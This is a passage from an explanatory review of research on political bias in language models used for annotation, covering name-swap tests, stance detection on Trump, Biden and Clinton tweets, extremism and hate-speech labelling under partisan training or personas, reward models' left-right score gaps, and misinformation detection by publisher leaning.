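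Elbouanani and colleagues conclude that political attributes are the main source of the bias. The control supports the broader conclusion that the models' judgments depend on what they have learned about real people. Using an invented name removes information about the politician's party, but also about their fame, scandals, crimes and achievements. To isolate the effect of party, researchers could give invented politicians a party label, as in the experiments with party cues.

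### What a name swap controls

A name swap keeps the rest of the sentence the same, so any change in the label comes from the name. But the same words can mean different things about different people. One sentence that passed the selection reads, "At the time, he also recommended that Mussolini and Hitler develop closer ties." Replacing Mussolini with Jacinda Ardern makes the sentence absurd, because she was born 35 years after Hitler died. Another sentence describes people who feared or hoped that Silvio Berlusconi would bring down the government over his personal affairs. Readers who remember Berlusconi's scandals will understand it at once, but may be puzzled if it names Merkel instead. A changed label in such cases may be a sensible reading of the sentence.

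Fame is harder to account for because it varies with party. The researchers chose the politicians mentioned most often in the news within each country and group, so a small far-right party may be represented only by a leader famous for provocation, while a large centre-left party may be represented by several ministers with ordinary careers. The models' labels also separated politicians associated with liberal democracies from those associated with authoritarian rule, which is a different division from left and right. Comparing politicians who are equally well known and have similar records in office would help separate these influences.

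No people labelled the swapped sentences, so the study can't show whether models react to names more than humans do. The human coders in the Austrian experiment also reacted to some party names.

Swaps can also give misleading results when researchers compare a model's answers with the original human labels. Maab, Hassan and Haider, in *How Stable are LLM Bias Judgments?* (2026), altered references to people and groups in American news sentences. When they replaced a name with a pronoun or a vague description, Qwen-14B changed its left, centre or right label for 24.7% of the sentences. Some of these label changes are reasonable, because "they" gives less information about a sentence's politics than "Democrats" does. In another version, they replaced groups with their opponents, such as Democrats with Republicans. This turns an attack on one side into an attack on the other, so the original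 label may no longer be correct. A lower accuracy score on these sentences could therefore mean that the model labelled the altered text correctly.

### Stance towards Trump, Biden, Sanders and Clinton

Stance studies usually compare a model's labels for real posts with human labels. *Mitigating Biases of Large Language Models in Stance Detection* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-2-70B, both now outdated, on three datasets, including P-Stance, which consists of tweets for or against Joe Biden, Bernie Sanders or Donald Trump.

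For each politician, the researchers computed the model's recall for each stance, then the standard deviation of those recalls. With only two stances, the standard deviation is half the difference between the recalls, so doubling the published figures gives the difference.

| Target | GPT-3.5: difference in recall | GPT-3.5: macro F1 | LLaMA-2: difference in recall | LLaMA-2: macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
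| Biden | 1 point | 0.83 | 5 points | 0.84 |
| Sanders | 10 points | 0.80 | 18 points | 0.77 |
| Trump | 22 points | 0.82 | 32 points | 0.78 |

GPT-3.5's F1 scores for Biden and Trump are almost the same, but it recognised one stance towards Trump much better than the other. A count of pro-Trump and anti-Trump tweets based on its labels would probably be wrong, while a similar count for Biden might be about right. The standard deviation has no sign, so these figures don't show which stance towards Trump the model missed more often.

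For Hillary Clinton, the standard deviation of recall was 29 points with GPT-3.5 and 12 with LLaMA-2. These figures are not comparable with those for Trump because the tweets about Clinton come from another dataset, SemEval-2016, which also has a neutral label. But both models labelled the same tweets about Clinton, so the tweets alone cannot explain why GPT-3.5's recall was so much more uneven.

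Li and colleagues call this "target preference bias", but the errors they print suggest a simpler cause for some of it. The LLM labelled a tweet mocking the Democrats' "hollow attempts to bash #Trump" as against Trump because of its harsh words, and labelled a tweet asking whether there is any Republican who isn't stupid as against Biden. In both cases, it mistook hostility towards a politician's opponents for hostility towards the politician. This mistake resembles the misread quotations in the Bundestag speeches. It will affect whichever side has more supporters who express their support by attacking the other.

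An instruction to judge only the text and leave out any attitude towards the target did not help. For Trump, GPT-3.5's difference in recall rose from 22 to 23 points. Li and colleagues had more success with a small additional model, which they trained on human labels to correct the LLM's answers. On SemEval-2016, it reduced GPT-3.5's average standard deviation from 13.5 to 7.7 points.

### When political side and label coincide

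*Examining the Influence of Political Bias on Large Language Model Performance* (Ng, Cruickshank and Lee, 2024) compared the F1 scores of eight models on left-leaning and right-leaning texts. It found significant gaps in all three of its datasets, but the gaps did not all favour the same side. The paper's text contradicts its table of scores on which side the models labelled better in two of the datasets, SemEval-2016 and Elections-2016, though according to both, the gaps in these two run in opposite directions.

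The way the researchers sorted the texts can explain much of this. In SemEval-2016, the targets include Clinton, feminism and legal abortion. Every text they counted as right-leaning opposes its target, and every text they counted as left-leaning supports it. A model that is better at recognising opposition than support will therefore classify the right-leaning texts more accurately, regardless of any political bias.

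Elections-2016 avoids this problem because it counts texts that support Trump or oppose Clinton as right-leaning, and texts that support Clinton or oppose Trump as left-leaning. An even fairer test would compare support for Trump with support for Clinton, and opposition to Trump with opposition to Clinton.

Ng and colleagues also changed how the prompt named the target. Adding the party, as in "Republican Candidate Donald Trump", gave an average F1 score of 0.40, compared with 0.39 without it. Using only the last name lowered the score to 0.37. The party name could still have affected individual labels, correcting some and spoiling others, with little change in the average.

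Unequal labels may also affect newer results. In *PolitiSky24*, DeepSeek-Chat-v3 had a macro F1 of 66.2% for Trump and 72.6% for Harris. If few of the Bluesky users in the test supported Trump, a handful of errors on that label could explain the lower score.

### Dialect and reading difficulty

A model may also infer a stance from how someone writes. Dubreuil, Gourru and colleagues (2025), in *Are Stereotypes Leading LLMs' Zero-Shot Stance Detection?*, tested this with GPT-3.5 and four smaller models: Mistral, Llama 3, Falcon and FLAN-T5. They used an automatic classifier to find P-Stance tweets in African American English, a dialect that not all African Americans speak and that some other people do. They also graded the reading difficulty of posts from two other datasets with the Flesch formula:

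score = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words ÷ sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables ÷ words)

Higher scores mean easier texts. One of these datasets, SCD, contains debate posts about abortion, gay rights, marijuana and Barack Obama, and the other, KE-MLM, contains tweets about Trump and Biden. The researchers balanced the groups so that each had equal numbers of supporting and opposing texts, which removes the label mix as an explanation. Their measure, equal opportunity, is a difference in recall:

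equal opportunity = recall of a stance in one group of texts − recall of the same stance in the other texts

Zero means the model detects the stance equally well in both. The next table gives the average size of the differences, ignoring their direction.

| | Mistral | Llama 3 | Falcon | FLAN-T5 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialect | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Reading difficulty | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.08 |

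The paper's abstract reports that LLMs wrongly associate African American English with opposition to Trump, but the results section reports "very little bias" for dialect and attributes this association to FLAN-T5 alone. The classifier identified only 339 tweets as African American English, or about 56 for each politician and stance. With so few tweets, chance alone would produce an average difference of 0.04 to 0.05 in a model that recognises 70% to 80% of each stance, so the true effect of dialect is probably small.

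Reading difficulty had larger effects on some topics. Most of the models were less likely to recognise opposition to marijuana in easy texts, and for Mistral the difference reached −0.4. This figure is uncertain because the dataset has only about 180 posts against marijuana, of which perhaps 20 are easy to read. Mistral, FLAN-T5 and GPT-3.5 also tended to label difficult texts as favouring Obama, while Falcon did the opposite.

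Dubreuil and colleagues did not test whether supporters of one party write more simply than supporters of another. If they do, a model that associates plain writing with a particular stance will make more errors on one party's texts, even when it ignores the politicians' names.

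## Hateful and extremist posts

Ideology here means the political leaning that researchers gave a model, or the political movement or group that a post mentions. A model that labels posts as hateful or extremist needs a threshold for how harsh a post must be to count. The threshold may be low for every post, or it may be lower for attacks on one political side than for similar attacks on the other, which is favouritism. When researchers gave models political roles, a small model mainly changed its overall threshold, while two larger ones became more sensitive to attacks on their own side. These experiments do not show that the same models favour a side without an assigned role.

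### Posts with far-left and far-right keywords

Dong, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Large Language Models for Online Extremism Research*, compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both since replaced, on tweets from 2023. They searched Twitter for far-right and far-left keywords and removed irrelevant results, leaving 250 tweets with far-right keywords and 292 with far-left ones.

Three of the researchers labelled each tweet separately, then discussed their disagreements until they reached a consensus. They counted a tweet as extremist if it encouraged violence or promoted prejudice or hostility towards a group. This included spreading false information to sow discord and supporting extremist organisations. They labelled 151 of the far-right tweets and 188 of the far-left tweets as extremist.

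The models then labelled 100 random tweets from each set. The results below are for the prompt that gave each model its best F1 score on the set it handled better. This prompt contained an instruction to act as a politically neutral expert and a one-sentence definition of an extremist post.

| | GPT-3.5, far right | GPT-3.5, far left | GPT-4, far right | GPT-4, far left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 for "extremist" | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.82 |
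| Extremist tweets missed | 1 of 59 | 5 of 66 | 0 of 59 | 20 of 66 |
| Other tweets labelled extremist | 24 of 41 | 8 of 34 | 10 of 41 | 0 of 34 |
| Signed error for "extremist" | +23 points | +3 points | +10 points | −20 points |

Both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used the label "extremist" more readily for the far-right tweets, where they missed fewer extremist tweets and wrongly labelled more of the others. This shared tendency is not visible in their F1 scores, by which GPT-3.5 did better on the far-left tweets and GPT-4 on the far-right ones. GPT-4 used the label less readily than GPT-3.5 in both sets. This corrected many of GPT-3.5's false alarms on the far-right tweets, but made GPT-4 miss almost a third of the extremist far-left ones.

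The far-right tweets were more explicit than the far-left ones because of the keywords the researchers used to find them. The far-right keywords are nearly all racist or antisemitic slurs, while the far-left ones are names of movements and ideas, such as "antifa", "anarchist" and "economic injustice". Almost every far-right tweet therefore contains a slur that could lead a model to label it extremist, whether or not it is. For example, GPT-4 labelled a tweet extremist when it only explained what two slurs mean. This error resembles the misread quotations in the Bundestag speeches.

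Dong and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 did better on far-right tweets partly because these often contain explicit violence. Their own labels give this little support, and the slurs are a more likely explanation. Of the 70 extremist tweets from each set in their second test, 5 far-right and 1 far-left contained direct threats, and 6 far-right and 8 far-left advocated or glorified violence.

The keywords also don't show which side an author is on, as the researchers acknowledge. One tweet with a far-left keyword attacks the left, accusing Democrats of ignoring "Antifa riots". The results for "far-left" tweets therefore partly measure how the models judge tweets by the left's opponents.

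Some of the human labels are debatable too. The researchers labeled one tweet extremist, while GPT-4 treated it as a strongly worded opinion. The tweet's author calls opponents "raging, bigoted racists" and mocks supporters of Donald Trump for believing in fantasies. The researchers' definition covered hostility based on political affiliation, which the shorter definition in the prompt did not mention. But GPT-4 missed even more extremist tweets when the prompt contained the researchers' detailed definition, so the shorter one can't be the main cause of the misses.

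A better comparison would use tweets that are equally harsh, with slurs in both sets or in neither.

### Training a model on partisan text

Researchers can also avoid comparing unequal posts by keeping the posts the same and changing the model's political leaning. *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (Feng, Park and colleagues, 2023) did this with RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019.

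1. They trained four copies of RoBERTa on additional text. Two copies received articles from left-leaning or right-leaning news outlets, and two received posts from left-leaning or right-leaning communities on Reddit. The researchers first filtered out text that seemed hateful.
2. They measured each copy's leaning with the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire of 62 statements that gives an economic and a social score from −10 to 10.
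3. They trained every copy on the same human-labelled examples of hate speech and tested it on the same posts.

Most copies' questionnaire scores changed only slightly. The left-leaning Reddit posts caused the largest change, shifting RoBERTa's social score from 2.97, on the conservative side, to −3.03, on the liberal side.

The copies performed almost equally well overall, with macro recall between 88.3% and 88.8%. The next table shows their scores, in percent, by the group the hate speech targeted.

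| Group targeted | Left news | Left Reddit | Right news | Right Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 89.9 | 89.8 | 88.8 | 88.0 |
| Muslims | 90.0 | 89.9 | 88.7 | 89.3 |
| LGBTQ+ people | 90.2 | 90.0 | 88.9 | 88.4 |
| Jews | 89.9 | 89.5 | 89.7 | 89.0 |
| Asian people | 91.6 | 90.7 | 90.6 | 89.7 |
| Latino people | 91.3 | 91.2 | 90.0 | 89.3 |
| Women | 86.8 | 87.4 | 86.4 | 86.0 |
| Christians | 87.8 | 87.7 | 89.6 | 87.7 |
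| Men | 85.6 | 86.2 | 86.9 | 83.7 |
| White people | 86.2 | 85.1 | 86.4 | 86.9 |

Both left-leaning copies did better than both right-leaning ones on hate speech against women and all six minority groups except Jews. Feng and colleagues write that right-leaning copies tend to do better on hate speech against men and white people. Both right-leaning copies did better for white people, although the one trained on news led the left-leaning news copy by only 0.1 points. For men, the result depends on the source of the training text, since the right-leaning news copy scored highest and the right-leaning Reddit copy lowest.

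These differences are small. For every group except men, the best and worst copies are at most about two points apart, and the paper gives no margins of error for individual groups.

The researchers repeated the experiment with misinformation, using material checked by the American fact-checker PolitiFact. The left-leaning copies were better at recognising misinformation from right-leaning media and worse at recognising it from left-leaning outlets such as CNN and the New York Times. The right-leaning copies showed the opposite pattern. For example, both right-leaning copies accepted a false text about Donald Trump and crime, and both left-leaning copies accepted one about Bernie Sanders and water prices.

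The left-leaning copies also did better on misinformation overall, with macro recall of 88.6% and 87.8%, compared with 86.5% and 86.0% for the right-leaning copies. The original RoBERTa scored 88.8%, so training it on partisan text did not improve its macro recall.

This experiment is good evidence that training text can cause unequal judgments, because the copies differed only in their additional training text. It is weaker evidence that the text's political leaning is the cause, because left-leaning and right-leaning sources also cover different subjects. A copy trained on more text about racism may recognise more racist expressions even if the text's political leaning has no effect. Training copies on left-leaning and right-leaning articles about the same events would help to separate the effect of political leaning from that of subject matter.

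Combining the judgments of the partisan copies raised macro recall to 90.2% for hate speech and 90.9% for misinformation, higher than any single copy achieved. Feng and colleagues attribute this to the copies' variety of political perspectives. But combining several models often improves accuracy whatever their politics, so a fair test would compare this mixed group with an equally large group of copies that share a leaning.

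### Giving a model a political persona

Researchers can also change a model's leaning without further training, by telling it to answer as a particular person. Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025), in *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, started from 200,000 computer-generated descriptions of fictional people, called personas. They had each model take the Political Compass Test as every persona and kept those that produced the most extreme answers. A "left persona" is therefore one that made the model answer like someone on the left.

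The models then labelled 688 Reddit posts that attack political groups. Human annotators had labelled all of these posts hateful, so a model's score is the share it flags as hateful. The next table shows this share for left and right personas.

| Group attacked | Llama-3.1-8B: left / right | Qwen2.5-32B: left / right | Llama-3.1-70B: left / right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 66.4% / 47.9% | 54.0% / 37.3% | 69.6% / 51.0% |
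| Communists | 65.0% / 43.0% | 51.1% / 39.0% | 68.8% / 55.0% |
| Democrats | 54.8% / 41.5% | 49.8% / 44.4% | 64.9% / 49.0% |
| Left-wingers | 60.5% / 42.0% | 48.4% / 35.1% | 61.2% / 41.4% |
| Right-wingers | 56.6% / 42.5% | 44.1% / 50.4% | 63.1% / 75.9% |
| Republicans | 51.2% / 40.6% | 45.1% / 51.4% | 55.5% / 68.0% |
| Conservatives | 56.2% / 42.0% | 43.4% / 50.9% | 53.9% / 61.6% |

In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest model, left personas flagged more posts than right personas no matter whom the posts attacked. In the two larger models, left and right personas each flagged more attacks on their own side.

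Many posts went unflagged under either kind of persona. One possible reason is that a definition of hate speech limited to groups such as religions or ethnic minorities would not cover an attack on Democrats, however harsh. The test contains no harmless posts, so it can't measure false alarms, and a model that flagged every post would get a perfect score.

### Separating strictness from favouritism

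Civelli and colleagues compare the personas with an odds ratio. The odds of flagging a post are the share of posts flagged divided by the share not flagged. For attacks on right-wingers, the calculation for Llama-3.1-70B is:

left personas: 0.631 ÷ 0.369 = 1.71

right personas: 0.759 ÷ 0.241 = 3.15

odds ratio: 1.71 ÷ 3.15 = 0.54

A ratio below 1 means that left personas were less likely to flag these attacks. The odds ratio for attacks on left-wingers is 2.23, so left personas were more likely to flag them.

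If a persona only made the model stricter or more lenient, the odds ratio would be about the same for attacks on the left and on the right. Dividing the ratio for attacks on the left by the ratio for attacks on the right therefore measures favouritism. A result of 1 means the persona changed only strictness, and a higher result means each persona was more protective of its own side. The next table shows this measure, calculated from the published odds ratios.

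| Groups compared | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-32B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-wingers and right-wingers | 2.12 ÷ 1.76 = 1.2 | 1.74 ÷ 0.78 = 2.2 | 2.23 ÷ 0.54 = 4.1 |
| Liberals and conservatives | 2.14 ÷ 1.77 = 1.2 | 1.98 ÷ 0.74 = 2.7 | 2.19 ÷ 0.73 = 3.0 |
| Democrats and Republicans | 1.71 ÷ 1.54 = 1.1 | 1.24 ÷ 0.78 = 1.6 | 1.93 ÷ 0.59 = 3.3 |

Multiplying the same two odds ratios and taking the square root gives an estimate of the change in strictness. For left-wingers and right-wingers, this is 1.9 for Llama-3.1-8B, 1.2 for Qwen2.5-32B and 1.1 for Llama-3.1-70B. So the personas mainly changed strictness in the smallest model and mainly produced favouritism in the other two.

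Larger models may be better at imitating partisans, or they may know more about which groups are political allies. But the evidence that size matters is limited, because only the two Llama models belong to the same family.

In a second study, *SUBDATA*, Bernardelle, Fröhling and colleagues (2024) found a change in strictness in three small models. They used 20 left and 20 right personas and 25,000 statements from existing hate speech datasets, 2,500 about each of ten groups. They expected left personas to be more protective of minorities and right personas to be more protective of majority groups, as in Feng and colleagues' experiment.

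With left personas, every model flagged more statements about every group, including men, Christians and white people. In Mistral-7B, where the personas had the largest effect, the odds ratio was 1.36 for statements about Black people and 1.39 for statements about white people. Similar ratios would be expected if the personas had changed the model's strictness without favouring either group.

The choice of model mattered much more than the choice of persona:

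| | Left personas | Right personas |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.1% | 48.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 39.4% | 32.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.4% | 19.3% |

Llama flagged about two and a half times as many statements as Qwen, while the personas changed a model's flagging rate by at most seven percentage points. Bernardelle and colleagues did not compare the models' labels with human labels, so these rates don't show which model was most accurate.

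Personas may matter most when the posts are about politics. Llama-3.1-8B had an overall odds ratio of 1.07 in this study, compared with 2.02 for the Reddit posts about political groups. The two studies used different numbers of personas, which may account for some of the difference.

Such changes may not show up in overall accuracy. Civelli and colleagues tested the personas on 10,000 posts from the hate speech data that Feng and colleagues had used. Llama-3.1-70B was 78.0% accurate without a persona and 78.3% accurate on average with one, but the share of posts it flagged ranged from 31.5% for personas on the authoritarian right to 36.7% for those on the libertarian left. The published precision and recall imply that only about 22% of the posts were hateful by the human labels, so all the personas flagged too many.

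### Why a persona effect does not show bias in the ordinary model

A persona is an instruction to judge posts as someone else would, so a model that becomes more protective of conservatives when it plays a conservative is following that instruction. The experiment shows that the model can imitate partisan judgments, but it doesn't show how the model judges posts without a persona.

To find that out, researchers would have to run the ordinary model on the same political posts. Civelli and colleagues tested their models without personas, but they report those results only for other data, which they did not divide by political side. The ordinary Llama-3.1-70B's labels would resemble those of its left personas if it flagged about 70% of the attacks on liberals and 54% of those on conservatives, and those of its right personas if it flagged 51% and 62%.

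Even that result would need careful interpretation, because the attacks on one group may be harsher than those on another. A stronger test would change only the group's name, for example from Democrats to Republicans, in posts that make sense with either name.

The same limit applies to the copies of RoBERTa. Their results show that partisan text can change a model's judgments, but they don't show which way the original model leans politically.

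A platform or researcher that adds a persona to a prompt, perhaps to include more perspectives, may introduce a bias that the model doesn't have without one. They could easily miss it if they checked only overall accuracy.

### How strict models are without personas

Ordinary models also differ greatly in strictness. *Two Wrongs, No Right*, the audit in which Mistral labelled far too many tweets as hateful, separately reports the share of harmful tweets that each of three 7B models misses and the share of harmless tweets that it labels harmful.

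| | Zephyr | Mistral | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful tweets missed | 31.6% | 5.1% | 6.5% |
| Other tweets labelled hateful | 23.9% | 60.4% | 53.3% |
| All tweets labelled hateful (humans: 43.0%) | 43.0% | 75.2% | 70.6% |
| Offensive tweets missed | 72.9% | 31.2% | 26.3% |
| Other tweets labelled offensive | 3.1% | 16.5% | 18.1% |

In a test of 500 tweets, the language model Zephyr missed 68 that humans had labelled hateful and wrongly labelled 68 others as hateful. Its total number of hateful tweets therefore matched the humans' total, so comparing only the totals would not have revealed these errors.

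Strictness also depends on the task. Mistral and Qwen2.5 were very strict about hate speech, but on offensive language, the share of harmful tweets they missed was larger than the share of harmless tweets they wrongly flagged.

The audit also tested three reworded prompts: one that stressed safety, one that described the model as a text-classification function, and one that let it reason before answering. With these prompts, Mistral still labelled between 65.0% and 70.0% of the tweets hateful, at least 22 percentage points more than the humans did.

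The audit doesn't break down the hate speech results by political side, so it can't show whether a model favours one side. But even equal error rates can distort a comparison of parties, as in the earlier example of supportive and hostile texts. Suppose that 20% of Party A's tweets and 60% of Party B's are hateful, and that Mistral's error rates are the same for both.

| Invented example | Party A | Party B |
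|---|---|---|
| Hateful tweets, human labels | 20% | 60% |
| Hateful tweets correctly labelled, as a share of all tweets | 0.20 × 94.9% = 19% | 0.60 × 94.9% = 57% |
| Other tweets labelled hateful, as a share of all tweets | 0.80 × 60.4% = 48% | 0.40 × 60.4% = 24% |
| **Hateful tweets, model labels** | **67%** | **81%** |
| **Signed error** | **+47 points** | **+21 points** |

The error is larger for the party with fewer hateful tweets, because it has more harmless tweets for the model to mislabel. The real difference between the parties is 40 points, but it is only 14 according to the model's labels. If a platform removed posts based on these labels, Party A would lose twice as many harmless tweets as Party B for the same number of tweets posted.

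### Comparing models with crowd workers and an expert

How often people disagree about posts can partly indicate how much of a model's error comes from the posts being unclear. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) examined labels for hostility towards immigrants on TikTok. Paid online crowd workers had labelled 1,200 items, and an independent expert relabelled 120 of them without seeing the workers' labels.

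| Compared with the expert | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Majority of the crowd workers | 88.3% |
| Individual crowd workers, on average | 84.6% |
| A Qwen model | 75.8% |

Individual crowd workers are the fairest comparison for the model, because a majority vote cancels out some individual mistakes. The model's rate of agreement with the expert was still about nine points lower than the average crowd worker's. With only 120 items, the size of this difference is uncertain.

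The expert agreed with the crowd workers' majority label on 96.3% of the items they had labelled unanimously, but on only 71.8% of those they disagreed on. Most of the disagreement was about whether an item was hostile rather than whether it concerned immigrants. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* similarly reports that crowd workers disagree more about texts that also divide models and other human coders.

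Reporting agreement separately for unanimous and disputed posts from each political side would help show how much of an agreement gap comes from unclear posts.

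## Truthfulness and reliability scores

Ideology here means the position a statement argues for, the leaning of its publisher or the party of its author. Researchers can check a hate speech label against human labels, even if people sometimes disagree, but they have no agreed standard for how highly a political opinion should score. Reward models, which score answers while an LLM is in training, still score such opinions. In a 2024 experiment, these models usually scored left-wing statements higher than right-wing ones on the same topic, even after training only on true and false statements about mostly non-political subjects. Fact-checking has an outside standard, but a model can still make more errors on one side because of its training examples or the sources it searches.

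### How reward models score answers

Many developers train LLMs to give better answers with a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback:

1. People compare two answers to the same question and choose the better one.
2. A reward model learns from these choices to give any answer a single number, the reward.
3. The LLM writes new answers, and training adjusts it towards answers with higher rewards.

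In the second step, the reward model typically learns scores that fit this formula:

chance that people prefer answer A to answer B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

If a reward model scores text A one point higher than text B, the predicted chance that A is preferred to B is 73%. This chance depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding ten points to every score would not change it. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) warn against comparing raw scores between reward models, because each model has its own scale.

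People's choice between two answers about whether the law should require paid family leave depends largely on their values, whereas an answer to an arithmetic question can be wrong. A reward model trained on the preferences of mostly left-wing people would score left-wing answers higher, and those scores would accurately reflect its training data. Comparing a model's scores for opposing political answers can therefore show which side it favours but not whether it should, and even treating equal scores as neutral assumes that both answers are equally good.

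### Left and right statements on the same topic

Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, tested reward models on TwinViews-13k, a collection of 13,855 pairs of political statements. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote a left-wing and a right-wing statement for each topic, with instructions to keep them similar in style and length. This is one of the pairs:

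| Side | Statement |
|---|---|
| Left | Paid family leave should be mandated by law to support working parents. |
| Right | Paid family leave should be voluntary and determined by employers. |

Two of the researchers read random samples of the statements and found none assigned to the wrong political side. A small LLM, Gemma-2B, gave left statements an average 81% chance of being liberal, but right statements only a 65% chance of being conservative. The right statements were therefore harder to recognise, at least for that model.

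The paired statements also differ in tone. In at least five of the nine pairs printed in the paper, the left-leaning statement supports a right or a public programme and the right-leaning one opposes or criticises it. On universal basic income, for example, the left-leaning statement promises financial security and the right-leaning one warns of dependency. A reward model that gives higher scores to friendly, constructive sentences would favour the left-leaning statement in such pairs even if it had no political leaning.

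The researchers first tested three existing reward models, from the projects RAFT, OpenAssistant and UltraRM, which had learned from ordinary human preferences. They measured the gap in standard deviations, so that the different scales would not matter:

gap = (average score of left statements − average score of right statements) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

All three models gave the left statements higher average scores, and the gap was wider in the larger models. The models also differ in their training data and methods, so size may not be the reason.

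### Training only on true and false statements

Human preferences mix several qualities, including helpfulness, politeness and truth. To isolate truth, Fulay and colleagues trained new reward models to score true statements above false ones. They used four sets of training data:

| Training data | Subject | Example of a true and a false statement |
|---|---|---|
| FEVER | Facts from Wikipedia | Usain Bolt sprints; he cannot compete in sports |
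| SciQ | Science | The ozone layer protects against UV radiation; it protects against pollution |
| TruthfulQA | Questions that tempt models into false answers | Saying "Bloody Mary" to a mirror shows only your reflection; it summons her |
| Generated facts | Simple facts and falsehoods written by GPT-4 and Gemini | Orangutans are great apes; Saturn is the fourth planet from the sun |

The researchers trained three sizes of Pythia, a family of open LLMs, on each of the four datasets, and repeated each of the 12 combinations five times with different splits of the data. None of the models had previously been trained on human preferences.

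In 11 of the 12 combinations, the left-leaning statements scored higher on average. The gap was usually larger in larger models. This surprised the researchers, because facts about sprinters and orangutans give no reason to prefer either side's view of family leave.

However, the 12 results are not independent, because all the models belong to the Pythia family and scored the same pairs. Any peculiarity of Pythia or of GPT-3.5's writing could affect all 12 results.

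### What the checks rule out

The lean doesn't depend on the political statements that Fulay and colleagues found in the training data, because they removed those statements before training the models in the main test. They searched the data for political keywords, read the matches, and found that about 2% of TruthfulQA and less than 1% of the other sets concerned politics, including 35 examples about climate change in SciQ. But Pythia had already been trained on a large amount of other text, and could have learned from it which political views tend to appear alongside scientific language.

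Another possible explanation is style. If false statements contain "not" more often, and right-wing statements do too, a model could learn to give both low scores. The researchers tested this with a much simpler program that learns only which sequences of up to three words are common in true and false statements. It has no other knowledge of language, so any political lean in its scores must come from wording.

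With the generated facts, the simple program leaned much as the reward models did, so wording may explain that result. With the other three sets, its lean was not clearly related to theirs. At least eight of the nine combinations that exclude the generated facts favoured the left. The check makes simple word patterns an unlikely explanation for those eight, but it can't rule out subtler features, such as a critical tone spread over a whole sentence.

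Fulay and colleagues estimated an overall gap in scores between right-leaning and left-leaning statements, and an adjustment to that gap for each topic. The next table shows the sum of the two for each topic. Positive values mean that right-leaning statements scored higher. The two columns use different scales, so values are comparable only within a column.

| Topic | Existing reward models | Models trained on truth |
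|---|---|---|
| Climate change | −1.37 | −0.07 |
| Renewable energy | −0.86 | −0.11 |
| Labor unions | −0.67 | −0.23 |
| LGBTQ+ rights | −0.54 | −0.12 |
| Healthcare | −0.54 | +0.02 |
| Death penalty | −0.48 | +0.15 |
| Taxation | +0.13 | +0.03 |

The truth-trained models' gap in favour of the left is more than three times as large on labor unions as on climate change, and on the death penalty they favour the right. If the models had learned to follow scientific consensus, one would expect the truth-trained ones to favour the left most strongly on climate change, since disputes about labor unions and the death penalty are not mainly about established facts. The models probably learned something other than truth, although the experiment doesn't show what.

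Fulay and colleagues tested small models that are now outdated. *EVALUESTEER* (2025) reports that more recent models, when used as reward models, also have leanings and favour answers with secular values that emphasise self-expression. These values may overlap with left-wing positions, but they aren't the same.

The wording of the question can also change the result. When Ghazaryan and Dönmez used the reward model INF-ORM-70B to score pleasant and unpleasant situations, it ranked 41.7% of the pairs correctly with one question and 69.3% with another, which asked for a pleasant situation. A score gap between political statements presented alone may therefore change when the same statements answer a user's question.

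### Reliable publishers mistaken for unreliable ones

Models that detect misinformation can be checked against an outside standard, though often a rough one. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2024), in *Yesterday's News*, collected 4.2 million articles published by 488 news publishers between 2017 and 2022. They took each publisher's political leaning and reliability from Media Bias/Fact Check, a volunteer-run website whose ratings correlate well with those of professional fact-checkers. They gave every article its publisher's label. "Unreliable" covered questionable sources, conspiracy or pseudoscience sites, and satire.

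The researchers then trained DeBERTa, a small language model, to recognise articles from unreliable publishers. To compare its errors on reliable publishers, they used a formula that amounts to this:

excess errors = (error rate for reliable publishers of one leaning ÷ error rate for all reliable publishers) − 1

Zero means publishers of that leaning have the average error rate, and 1 means they have twice the average. In some years, reliable right-leaning publishers came close to 1. Verhoeven and colleagues describe this as nearly twice the error rate of left-leaning and centrist publishers, but the formula compares right-leaning publishers with all reliable publishers, including themselves.

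The researchers also estimated accuracy for each kind of publisher with a regression that accounts for other differences, such as the number of training articles. The error rates in the next table are calculated from those estimates.

| Type of publisher | Error | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | Flagged as unreliable | 13.8% | 7.1% | 21.0% |
| Questionable | Missed | 53.9% | 53.9% | 69.1% |
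| Conspiracy or pseudoscience | Missed | 67.5% | 20.6% | 68.8% |

If the three groups of reliable publishers were weighted equally, their average error rate would be 14.0%, and the formula would give 21.0 ÷ 14.0 − 1 = 0.5 for the right.

The model wrongly flagged reliable publishers more often on the right, but it also missed questionable ones more often there. It was probably worse at telling reliable and unreliable right-leaning publishers apart. If it had simply flagged right-leaning publishers more readily, it would have missed fewer questionable ones.

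One reason may be that unreliable publishers in the training data were much more common on the right than on the left, so the model could learn to treat right-wing language as a sign of unreliability. This would produce false alarms, but it would not explain the extra misses.

In another experiment, the model performed worse on articles from a political side that the researchers had left out of its training. They measured performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect classification and 0 for chance. When trained without left-leaning articles, the model scored 0.49 on new articles like those in training and 0.30 on left-leaning ones. When trained without right-leaning articles, it scored 0.56 on new articles like those in training and 0.19 on right-leaning ones.

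Labeling articles by publisher could also contribute to the errors, as in the tests of news slant. Verhoeven and colleagues read 157 articles from across the publisher categories and judged only 30 not credible, 26 of which came from questionable or conspiracy publishers. When the model failed to flag an article from an unreliable publisher, the article itself may often have been credible.

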